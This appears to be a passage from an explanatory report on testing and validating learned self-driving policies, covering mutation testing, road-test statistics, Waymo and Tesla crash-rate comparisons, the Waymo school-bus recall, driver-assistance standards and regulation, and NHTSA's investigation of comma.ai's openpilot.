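Finally, developers run the same recorded drives on the training machine and on the car's chip, then compare the outputs. Both runs have to start with the raw camera frames so that the comparison also covers the padding. The compiler that converts the network for the chip can also change the network's outputs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) calls compilers a critical but understudied part of AI software.

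If the two machines give the same output, the network was moved to the car correctly, but that output may still be wrong. Wen and colleagues cite research in which comparing the outputs of ordinary processors and graphics processors missed 30 of 31 silent bugs that another method had found.

### How common these faults are

Surveys of real bugs show that loss errors occur but give no reliable rate for driving policies. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) draws on 1,059 online discussions, bug reports and code changes, and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. It identifies 375 faults of 92 types. Its category for loss function faults covers both choosing an unsuitable loss and calculating the chosen one wrongly.

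The counts depend heavily on the source. Wrong training labels came up 12 times in the interviews but only once in the online material, while data arrays of the wrong shape came up five times in the interviews and 21 times online. Unlike a wrong label, an array of the wrong shape often produces an error message that a programmer can ask about. Public bug reports therefore probably undercount objective errors.

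*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 bugs in the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. Incorrectly implemented algorithms caused 139 of them, wrongly assigned values caused 47, and numerical errors caused 29. Almost half of the numerical errors (14 of 29) directly affected driving, compared with 28% of all bugs. This is a reason to test units and signs carefully, although the sample is small. The study can't show how often training goes wrong, because both systems are modular and the study's list of causes has no category for training faults.

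Automatic checks of the network can detect only some real bugs. Gwardys examined 28 reported PyTorch bugs, of which 13 caused a visible error, six were actually questions and nine were silent. Only three of the silent bugs were of a kind that torchtest2 can detect, and it flagged all three. The other six were problems such as shuffling the images and their labels separately. Of 18 silent errors from the TrainCheck study, only three were of a kind that torchtest2 can detect.

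### Testing the checks with deliberate mistakes

Because real faults are hard to collect and reproduce, researchers often insert artificial ones. In mutation testing, they make a small change to a working program, such as altering its training labels, and check whether the tests detect it. In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) derived 35 kinds of change from studies of real faults and built a tool that makes 24 of them, including changes to the loss function.

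Training involves chance, so one bad result does not prove that a test has detected the change. DeepCrime therefore trains the original and the altered program 20 times each, and counts the change as detected only if accuracy, or another measure of quality, differs by a statistically significant amount of at least half a standard deviation. With one setting for each of the 24 changes, a team would need 20 + 24 × 20 = 500 training runs, which is hardly practical for a large driving policy.

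The tool also scores the test data. Suppose that, for deletions of up to 99% of the examples, the training data reveal any deletion above 5%, but the test data reveal only those above 25%. The test data then cover 74 of the 94 percentage points that the training data cover, a score of 0.79. A high score would be little evidence that the test data can reveal the lateral sign error if the loss itself were used to measure quality.

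A faster method is to alter the trained network directly, which one earlier study found takes about 150 times less computing time. But *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) found that faults inserted before training behave more like real ones.

For the loss code, a team can avoid retraining. It can change m + y to m − y on purpose, or remove a mask, and run only the hand-computed cases, which takes seconds. If they all still pass, the cases are too weak, perhaps because every one has the car in the middle of the lane. Similarly, where a tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline inserts that fault into a copy of the data and requires the check to catch it.

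### What independence costs

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal test can recognise every silent bug, because the right result depends on what the code is meant to do. Someone therefore has to state the intended result separately from the code. This work includes writing and maintaining a second loss function, fitting instruments to cars, and investigating disagreements that turn out to be harmless.

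Independence is also hard to achieve within one team. Suppose two programmers each get a formula wrong in 10% of cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 1% of cases. If half of each programmer's mistakes came from the same ambiguous sentence in the specification, both would be wrong in at least 5%. Comparing the two programs would not reveal these shared mistakes, because the programs would agree.

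A single team can still separate some of the work. One person can write the expected results before another writes the loss. The team can state its pass criteria in metres and take lane positions from a simulator's map instead of from the team's recordings. It can also use a simulator built by others, as comma.ai does with MetaDrive. None of this helps if everyone on the team has the same wrong idea of good driving, so it helps to have an outsider review the criteria and watch some of the drives.

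Sometimes a team has no independent reference. Wen and colleagues had none for the layers of one new language model, so Plumbline left those layers unjudged instead of passing them. A driving team that can measure lane position only with its own localiser can likewise record the accuracy of its targets as untested.

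## Testing on real roads

Some faults get through every check of the loss, the training targets and the simulated driving, and developers find them only when the policy drives among people unaware of the test. To limit the harm, developers increase a new policy's exposure in stages, although the stages and their order vary by company.

### From the track to the full fleet

On a closed track, engineers check that the car carries out the policy's commands and that a person can always override them. They can also stage hazards with dummies. The policy goes on to the next phase of testing when it completes a fixed list of manoeuvres, such as stopping for a stationary car from several speeds.

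A trained safety driver then supervises the car on public roads. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, describes how the driver takes control when a failure seems imminent, and engineers later work out what the car would have done without help. The cars in Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and were involved in 11 crashes.

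In shadow mode, the new policy receives live camera images and computes its actions, but a human or an older version controls the car. The software records when the new policy's actions differ from those actually taken. Suppose that in 100,000 miles the new policy requests hard braking 40 times when the human does not brake. Engineers watch the 40 clips and find no hazard in 35 of them. The policy would have braked hard unnecessarily about once every 2,900 miles, which is reason enough not to release it.

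Shadow mode adds no risk and uses real sensors in real traffic. But it is an open-loop test, so it can fail to reveal that a policy would let the car drift.

Next, a small group of users gets the policy. If 50 volunteers each drive 200 miles with it in a week, they cover 10,000 miles. A fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles has a 63% chance of appearing in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. A fault that occurs once in a million miles has only an 8% chance of appearing in eight weeks, about as long as openpilot 0.11 spent with volunteers. Such faults usually appear only after the full release, so developers have to keep monitoring the fleet and be able to withdraw a version quickly.

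Companies publish little about what a policy must achieve to advance. Waymo checks each release candidate against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving and the company's operations. It also prepares a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe. As evidence of improvement, comma.ai's *openpilot 0.11* reports that volunteers with the new model chose Experimental mode, in which the policy also controls speed, over conventional cruise control. The release notes give no threshold that a model must reach.

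### comma.ai's field comparison

Goff and colleagues compared their two on-policy versions in the cars of 500 openpilot users over about two months:

| Training simulator | Trips | Time engaged | Distance engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprojective | 47,047 | 27.63% | 48.10% |
| World model | 40,026 | 29.92% | 52.49% |

Users had the system on for about half the distance they drove but less than a third of the time. They therefore drove about two and a half times as fast with it on as with it off, which suggests they used it mainly on motorways and other fast roads. The figures are much weaker evidence about driving in towns, and they cover only steering.

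The policy trained in the world model was engaged for 4.4 percentage points more of the distance. That is a useful gain if the policy caused it, but a difference in where people drove could have produced the same gain. Suppose users engage the system for 80% of their motorway distance and 20% of the rest. If motorways made up 47% of their driving with one policy and 54% with the other, the share engaged would rise from 48% to 52% even if the policies were identical. Goff and colleagues do not say they assigned the policies at random, and they give no confidence intervals. Many trips by one driver reflect the same habits, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of trips.

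Engagement measures whether people find a system useful and trust it. Drivers leave it on because it saves effort and nothing alarming has happened so far. If a fault occurs once every 100,000 miles, someone who drives 500 miles a month with the system on has a 1% chance of encountering it in two months. The other 99% of such drivers won't encounter it, so they have no reason to use the system less.

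High engagement can even accompany greater danger. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising partial automation is monotonous and tiring, and that many drivers trust these systems too much. If a smoother policy leads drivers to stop watching the road, engagement rises but they become less able to correct its mistakes.

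### Why disengagement counts mislead

Counting disengagements can mislead as a measure of failure, because most disengagements of a driver-assistance system are routine. Suppose drivers take over 100 times in a given distance, 98 times to leave the motorway and twice to avoid a crash. With a new version that handles half of the exits, they take over 49 times to leave the motorway but four times to avoid a crash. The total falls from 100 to 53, although the driving has become more dangerous.

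The disengagement count also depends on the road and the driver. A policy tested in a city centre will have more disengagements per mile than an equally good one tested on a motorway. A safety driver told to take over at the slightest doubt will produce more than one who waits. A company can therefore make its results look better by telling its drivers to wait longer, but this makes the test riskier. The worst failures may not be counted at all, because drivers don't take over when they fail to notice the danger.

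A count of disengagements becomes more useful when engineers sort them by cause and replay the serious ones in a simulator, letting the policy continue from the moment of the takeover. They can then estimate how many would have ended in a collision. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the simulator models the way other road users would have reacted.

### How many miles without a death

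Crashes are a better measure of safety than either engagement or disengagements, but the worst ones are rare. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to demonstrate that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If p is the probability of a death in any one mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, this probability has to be no more than 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

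n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and, for a very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Turned round, the formula gives an upper bound for the rate after n miles without a failure:

p ≤ 3/n

After a million miles without a death, developers can claim only that the death rate is below 3 per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. Human drivers in the US have about one death per 100 million miles.

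Kalra and Paddock used the rate for 2013. The table repeats their calculation with the full-year rate for 2025 from TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by a US transport research group, and the estimate for early 2026 from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*:

| Period | US deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
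|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| January to June 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |

The latest figure may be a little lower than the full-year rate will be. In 2025, the rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the full year.

A single death raises the upper bound to about 4.74/n, so a fleet would need to drive 435 million miles to bring the bound down to the 2013 rate. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much more driving. A fleet with the human death rate would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

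Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026. At its pace between those dates, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, though 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

Waymo's total mileage is now close to the RAND figure, but this doesn't show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. RAND's calculation assumes no deaths in crashes involving the cars, whoever is at fault, and uses a national death rate that includes motorways and rural roads. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, so it groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury.

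### What an update does to earlier miles

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes, as the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A driving company regularly changes both by releasing new software and entering new cities.

Waymo drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. If it replaced its software every eight weeks, each version would cover about 31 million miles. Even if a version had no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate, based on its own miles alone, would be 3 per 31 million miles, or 9.7 per 100 million, about nine times the human rate. To claim a lower rate, the company would have to argue that evidence from earlier versions still applies.

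That argument is reasonable for a small change that engineers can isolate and test. It is weaker for a retrained end-to-end policy, because retraining can unintentionally change how the policy drives in other situations.

Combining miles from different software versions can also hide a deterioration. Suppose earlier versions drove 250 million miles with 0.7 injury crashes per million, and a new version drives 20 million with twice that rate. The combined rate rises only from 0.70 to 0.75. On its own, the new version has 28 crashes where 14 would be expected, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Engineers can therefore detect a doubling of injury crashes within one release, but they would have to wait far longer to detect a doubling of deaths.

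Waymo's published rates mostly combine all its software versions. The company argues that splitting the data would reduce its statistical power, that recent miles make up most of the total anyway, and that studies of features such as automatic emergency braking also combine different products. Combining versions is a fair way to measure the effect of the service so far, but not the safety of a new release.

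### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's figures to June 2026 cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They include every crash of the relevant kind, whoever caused it:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
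| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo takes their crashes from police records and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the comparison group. Across the US in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so counting crashes instead would distort the result considerably.

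The differences are too large to be due to chance. About three Waymo crashes caused serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected, and the interval for that reduction is 79% to 85%. These intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark.

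*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, applied the same approach to the first 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections* gives a confidence interval of 87% to 99% for the reduction in such collisions that caused injuries. The reduction is smaller for front-to-rear collisions, which account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes in the latest data, 48% fewer than the benchmark.

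One weak point is the adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the injury benchmark to match. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. However, the exact percentage depends on a national estimate that may not suit each city.

Waymo cars also drive empty between passengers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that this exposes fewer people to injury and can artificially lower the injury rate. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries. That is a good answer for the overall result, but empty cars may still account for part of the reduction in injuries.

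The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that this standard is far too low. Waymo addresses the age of the cars by citing a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles, made with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages. No similar comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

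In the best outside check, IIHS researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They kept only the crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, so the 68% figure has a range of about 59% to 75% from chance alone. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

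The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, though that figure is based on few miles. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistencies in those judgments may explain the San Francisco result.

These studies are strong evidence that Waymo's service has had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets it covers. They are weaker evidence about end-to-end policies, because Waymo's system still uses a lot of classical detection. Researchers cannot extend the results to other driverless fleets. IIHS also counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise and ten by Zoox, but could not calculate crash rates because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

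### Tesla's miles per crash

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in use, one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it, and a US average of one per 702,000 miles. By these figures, Autopilot appears to be nine times as safe as the average driver.

The main objection to comparing crash rates with and without Autopilot is that people use it mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, and a system has no effect on safety. If 90% of miles with the system and 30% of miles without it are on motorways, the crash rates would be 0.65 and 1.55 per million miles respectively. The rate with the system would be 58% lower only because of the difference in roads.

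Tesla counts only crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deploys, while the national average includes many milder crashes reported to the police. Teslas are also newer than the average car. Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot removes most of these differences, but not the difference in the roads they are driven on.

A person also supervises Autopilot and prevents some of its crashes, so Tesla's figure describes the driver and the system together, whereas Waymo's describes a car with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's rate converts to 0.16 crashes per million miles. That is lower than Waymo's rate of 0.29 for crashes that deployed an airbag in any vehicle, but higher than its rate of 0.05 for crashes that deployed one in Waymo's own car. The second definition is closer to Tesla's, but the two companies' rates still can't be ranked because the roads and the supervision differ.

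### The school-bus recall

A driverless fleet can have a very low crash rate and still develop a dangerous fault. In US states such as Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, several Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation for why its cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus. The software already had a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Together, the feature and the new predictions sometimes led a waiting car to calculate that it was in the bus's way and had to clear the path.

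When NHTSA opened its investigation in October, it noted that Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July. If Waymo's account is right, the fault could not have appeared during those miles, because the cars were running earlier software. However, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

The fault was also hard to find by ordinary driving. Waymo linked 12 police citations to it over about seven weeks, when its cars were driving some two million miles a week. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a 100,000-mile trial with safety drivers would have had about an 8% chance of producing one. No collision occurred, so the fault did not affect crash rates either.

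A simulated test could have found the fault much more cheaply, but only if it kept the bus stationary for long enough. The faulty release would have passed a test that ended once the car stopped. Developers also have to think of the situation before they can simulate it, and this fault came from combining two features that each had a sensible purpose.

Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Waymo installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. By then Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents. In one, Michigan Public (2025) reported, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

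The incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. This failure was different from the one in the recall, and a simulation of the driving software alone would not have included the assistant's error.

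In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and has not yet reached a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

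### What the road adds, and who bears the risk

Testing on real roads exposes a policy to situations that developers forgot to simulate, such as a mistake by a remote assistant or a driver who responds differently to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one. It also shows how often each situation occurs, and developers need this road data to set realistic frequencies in a simulator.

A simulator can put the old and new software through exactly the same situation. Waymo has also used simulation to study deaths, which it can't yet measure from its road data. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurate the reconstructions are, and they can't include new kinds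 of crash that the software might cause.

The other important difference is that failures on the road can hurt people. A release that caused one serious crash per million miles would cause about four in its first week across Waymo's fleet. If Waymo first released it to only 1% of the cars, the chance of a serious crash that week would be about 4%. Staged release reduces the harm from a fault, but the fault also takes longer to find.

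RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues that keeping autonomous cars off the road until they are nearly perfect could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths, because the technology improves faster in use. This is a strong argument for releasing a system that already drives more safely than people do. But it doesn't justify testing every new version on the public, since a new version may be worse than the one it replaces.

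Pedestrians and other drivers can't decline to take part in road tests the way passengers and volunteers can. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed its recent software changes were sufficient. According to the district's lawyer, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of the 19 school bus incidents happened after Waymo wrote to reassure the district about those changes.

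## How driver-assistance products are validated

A driver-assistance system can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in a driverless taxi, because the person behind the wheel has to correct them. Its developers therefore need to show that the driver and the system are safe together. In the simplest model,

crashes per mile = r × q

Here r is the number of mistakes per mile that would cause a crash if nobody intervened, and q is the share of those mistakes that the driver fails to correct. Suppose a system makes one such mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers miss one in 1,000 of them, which gives one crash per million miles. A new version makes one mistake every 100,000 miles, but drivers come to trust it and miss one in five. The crash rate doubles to one per 500,000 miles, even though the policy is better.

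Scores on recorded drives and simulator runs give information about how often the system makes errors, but almost none about how often the driver fails to correct them. To reduce those failures, companies limit how suddenly the system can act and monitor whether the driver is watching.

### Limits on steering and braking commands

openpilot's policy does not control the car directly. A separate program on a small processor checks each steering, accelerator and brake command before it reaches the car's electronics, and blocks any that exceeds fixed limits. comma.ai built this safety code around two requirements. The driver must always be able to take over at once by pressing a pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react.

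openpilot takes its main figures from international standards for cruise control and lane-keeping. It may brake at up to 3.5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The sideways acceleration may reach about 3 m/s² and may grow by about 5 m/s² each second, although on many cars the safety code limits the steering force instead.

If a faulty policy steers as hard as these limits allow on a straight road, the sideways acceleration takes 0.6 seconds to reach its maximum. By then the car has moved 18 cm to the side, and it reaches the edge of its lane, a metre to the side of where it started, in another half-second. The driver therefore has about 1.1 seconds to react, which is enough for someone with their hands on the wheel but not for someone looking at a phone.

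Because the safety code is ordinary written rules, comma.ai can test it conventionally, with simulated commands for each type of car. The company also checks these tests with the mutation testing described earlier. Suppose a tool changes the braking limit from 3.5 to 4 m/s². If the tests include only commands of 2 and 6 m/s², they all still pass, which shows the developers that they need a test just above 3.5 m/s². This takes far less computing than mutation testing of a driving policy because there is no network to retrain.

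None of this examines the learned policy. The safety code has no information about the road, so a gentle turn towards a barrier passes every check. The code can also only restrict what the policy does, so it doesn't intervene if the system fails to brake for a stopped car, because failing to brake exceeds no limit.

The braking limit protects against a sudden stop for a hazard that isn't there, but it also lengthens the stopping distance. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 129 m to stop at 3.5 m/s², compared with 56 m at 8 m/s², a typical emergency stop. comma.ai acknowledges that openpilot's design limits its braking and that stationary vehicles in the same lane may affect its cruise control, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese report on the company.

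### Monitoring the driver

openpilot's device has a second camera facing the driver. A neural network estimates where the driver's head is pointing and whether the eyes are open, and the software gives increasingly urgent warnings if the driver seems distracted. Developers can test the network on labelled video, although comma.ai's own model behaved differently on the car's chip than it had in offline tests.

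A monitoring system can correctly classify where a driver is looking and still fail to detect distraction. Suppose it warns after five continuous seconds of looking away, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 150 m. A driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for four seconds and then at the road for one will never get a warning, despite looking away 80% of the time. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* therefore calls for US performance requirements under which monitoring must detect accumulated short distractions and distinguish a glance at the road from a glance at a device held in the same line of sight.

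The system needs a safe response if the driver ignores the warnings. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in a Chinese car-industry magazine, points out that openpilot's options depend on the car. Where it controls both steering and speed, it can slow the car. Where the factory cruise control sets the speed, openpilot may only be able to warn the driver or stop steering. Stopping steering at motorway speed is also unsafe if the driver is unresponsive.

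### Standards for faults and for missing abilities

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S, from 1 to 3), exposure (E, from 1 to 4) and controllability (C, from 1 to 3). The sum of the three ratings determines how rigorously they must design and test the part. A sum of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest.

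The controllability score accounts for the human driver. It is 1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm, 2 if at least 90% could, and 3 otherwise. For example, a fault that steers the car out of its lane on a motorway might have S = 3 and E = 4. If at least 99% of drivers would correct it, the total is 8 and the part needs level B. If more than 10% would not, the total is 10 and the part needs level D. Assuming that drivers are attentive therefore reduces the required work from level D to level B.

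comma.ai's *Safety* page states that the company observes the guidelines of ISO 26262 and applies strict coding rules to the parts of openpilot that affect safety. That is the company's own description, not a certificate from an outside assessor. The standard also fits the safety code much better than the policy. A network that runs exactly as designed but doesn't recognise a stopped lorry has not malfunctioned.

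ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended function, including hazards from limited sensors or algorithms and from foreseeable misuse. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They make the known hazardous ones safe and search for unknown hazardous ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessment therefore includes the learned policy, as well as foreseeable problems such as a driver falling asleep. But the standard doesn't set a threshold for acceptable risk, so two companies can follow it and accept very different levels of risk.

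### What the ratings measure

Euro NCAP tests the finished car on a track, so its assisted-driving grades depend on how the policy behaves, even though the testers never see the network. They check how the car steers in bends and responds to slower, stationary and merging cars. They also assess how well it keeps the driver engaged and what it does in an emergency.

In the first version of the scheme, from 2020, the competence score was the lower of the marks for assistance and driver engagement. Tesla's Model 3 got 87 for assistance but only 36 for engagement, so its competence score was 36. Adding 95 for its emergency systems gave it 131 out of 200, a grade of "moderate". The rule works much like r × q, because good steering cannot compensate for a driver who has stopped watching.

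The IIHS ratings, which began in 2024, cover safeguards against driver inattention and misuse. The institute checks whether a system notices an inattentive driver, how quickly it warns them, and whether it refuses to work when the seat belt is undone or automatic emergency braking is switched off. It does not score how well the car steers, so a car with a mediocre driving policy could get a good rating if its safeguards were good. IIHS rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor and only one acceptable.

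*2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), by the US motoring organisation AAA, evaluated driver-assistance systems in congested traffic. Testers recorded 533 notable events, one every 3.2 miles on average. The most common was a poor response to a vehicle cutting in (199 events), followed by poor lane centring (151). The systems failed to slow down enough in 43 cases.

The testers had to intervene in 451 of the 533 events, or about once every 3.8 miles. This is evidence that 2025 systems needed constant supervision in heavy traffic. The testers were looking for faults, so their interventions are weak evidence of how reliably owners would supervise the systems.

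All three organisations mainly assess systems that carmakers build into their cars. Consumer Reports rated comma.ai's earlier device highly in 2020, as 汽车商业评论 notes, but openpilot's policy has been replaced many times since.

### Self-certification and type approval

In the US, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The government does not approve a model before it goes on sale, and no federal standard includes a test of how well a Level 2 system steers. Once a model is on sale, NHTSA can investigate it and seek a recall if it finds a defect. The NTSB believes the lack of federal guidance for these systems has left critical gaps, including in how manufacturers deal with known limitations and keep drivers engaged.

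NHTSA can also ask for a manufacturer's evidence at any time. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026), the agency began auditing the technical data behind Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, as Tesla started commercial service with the vehicle in September 2026.

comma.ai met this system early. In 2016 NHTSA asked for information on its first product, the comma one, and warned of a "high likelihood" that some drivers would use it beyond its intended purpose. The Robot Report puts the fine for not answering at $21,000 a day. George Hotz cancelled the product, and about a month later the company published its software for anyone to use.

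In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, sets the rules for driver control assistance systems. The manufacturer documents what the system can and cannot do, and the authority audits how the company manages safety. Testers drive the car on a track and on public roads. The system has to warn a driver who has looked away for about five seconds. The manufacturer must not describe the system in a way that misleads buyers, and after approval it must report safety-critical events.

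Regulation 171 tests the policy's behaviour but has no specific check for a wrong loss function or training target. It applies to vehicles as manufacturers build them. An owner who adds a device later is altering an approved car, and national rules determine whether that is legal. comma.ai mainly supports models sold in the US.

Rules for driverless systems require more, mainly a safety case, because no driver is there to reduce q. A safety case divides a broad claim, such as that the car is acceptably safe in a certain city, into smaller claims until each can be supported by evidence. It must also list its assumptions, which should be monitored after release to see whether they still hold. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case should cover, including the data used for machine learning, and calls for an independent assessment.

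| Rules | Type of system | Who checks before release | Evidence required | Is the learned policy examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Driver assistance | The manufacturer | Certification of the vehicle, then crash reports | No |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance | Approval authority | Audit, track and road tests, reports from use | Through its behaviour |
| US federal rules | Driverless | The manufacturer, unless the vehicle needs an exemption | Certification of the vehicle, then crash reports | No |
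| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless | Approval authority | Audit, scenario tests, credible simulation, reports from use | Through its behaviour |
| UN Regulation 185 | Driverless | Approval authority | Safety case, audit, tests, reports from use | Through its behaviour and the safety case |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Driverless | Independent assessor | Safety case | Yes, including its training data |

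Some US states also require a permit for driverless cars. Federal policy is still developing. In a notice of 31 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on interim guidance for exemptions that allow the commercial use of automated vehicles, and later extended the comment period by 30 days.

A safety case for openpilot would need to show at least three things: that the policy's mistakes develop slowly enough for the driver to correct, that the driver is watching when they happen, and that a watching driver reacts correctly. The safety code and its tests are good evidence for part of the first. There is much less published evidence for the other two.

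### The comma.ai investigation

On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, into comma.ai's three latest devices and openpilot. The agency's opening document, quoted by Lambert, covers an estimated 30,000 devices and five crashes. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. In each crash, a car with a comma.ai device ran into a vehicle in its own lane that was stopped, moving slowly or merging. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

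Public records describe three of the crashes in some detail:

- In Missouri in September 2025, a 2020 Honda Accord hit the vehicle ahead at about 82 mph and caused serious injuries. According to police and court documents cited by Honda, the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep.
- In Louisiana in February 2026, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car standing in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died.
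- In Utah in July 2026, a 2021 Toyota Corolla hit a stopped car at about 56 mph.

The other fatal crash is harder to identify. Lambert searched NHTSA's published crash data and found only four of the five reports.

NHTSA has confirmed that openpilot was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", but has not established that it was driving in all five cases. A device can be switched on without controlling the car. Even if openpilot was engaged, it may only have been steering while the factory cruise control set the speed. As 汽车商业评论 explains, investigators have to find out which system controlled the steering, the accelerator and the brakes in each crash.

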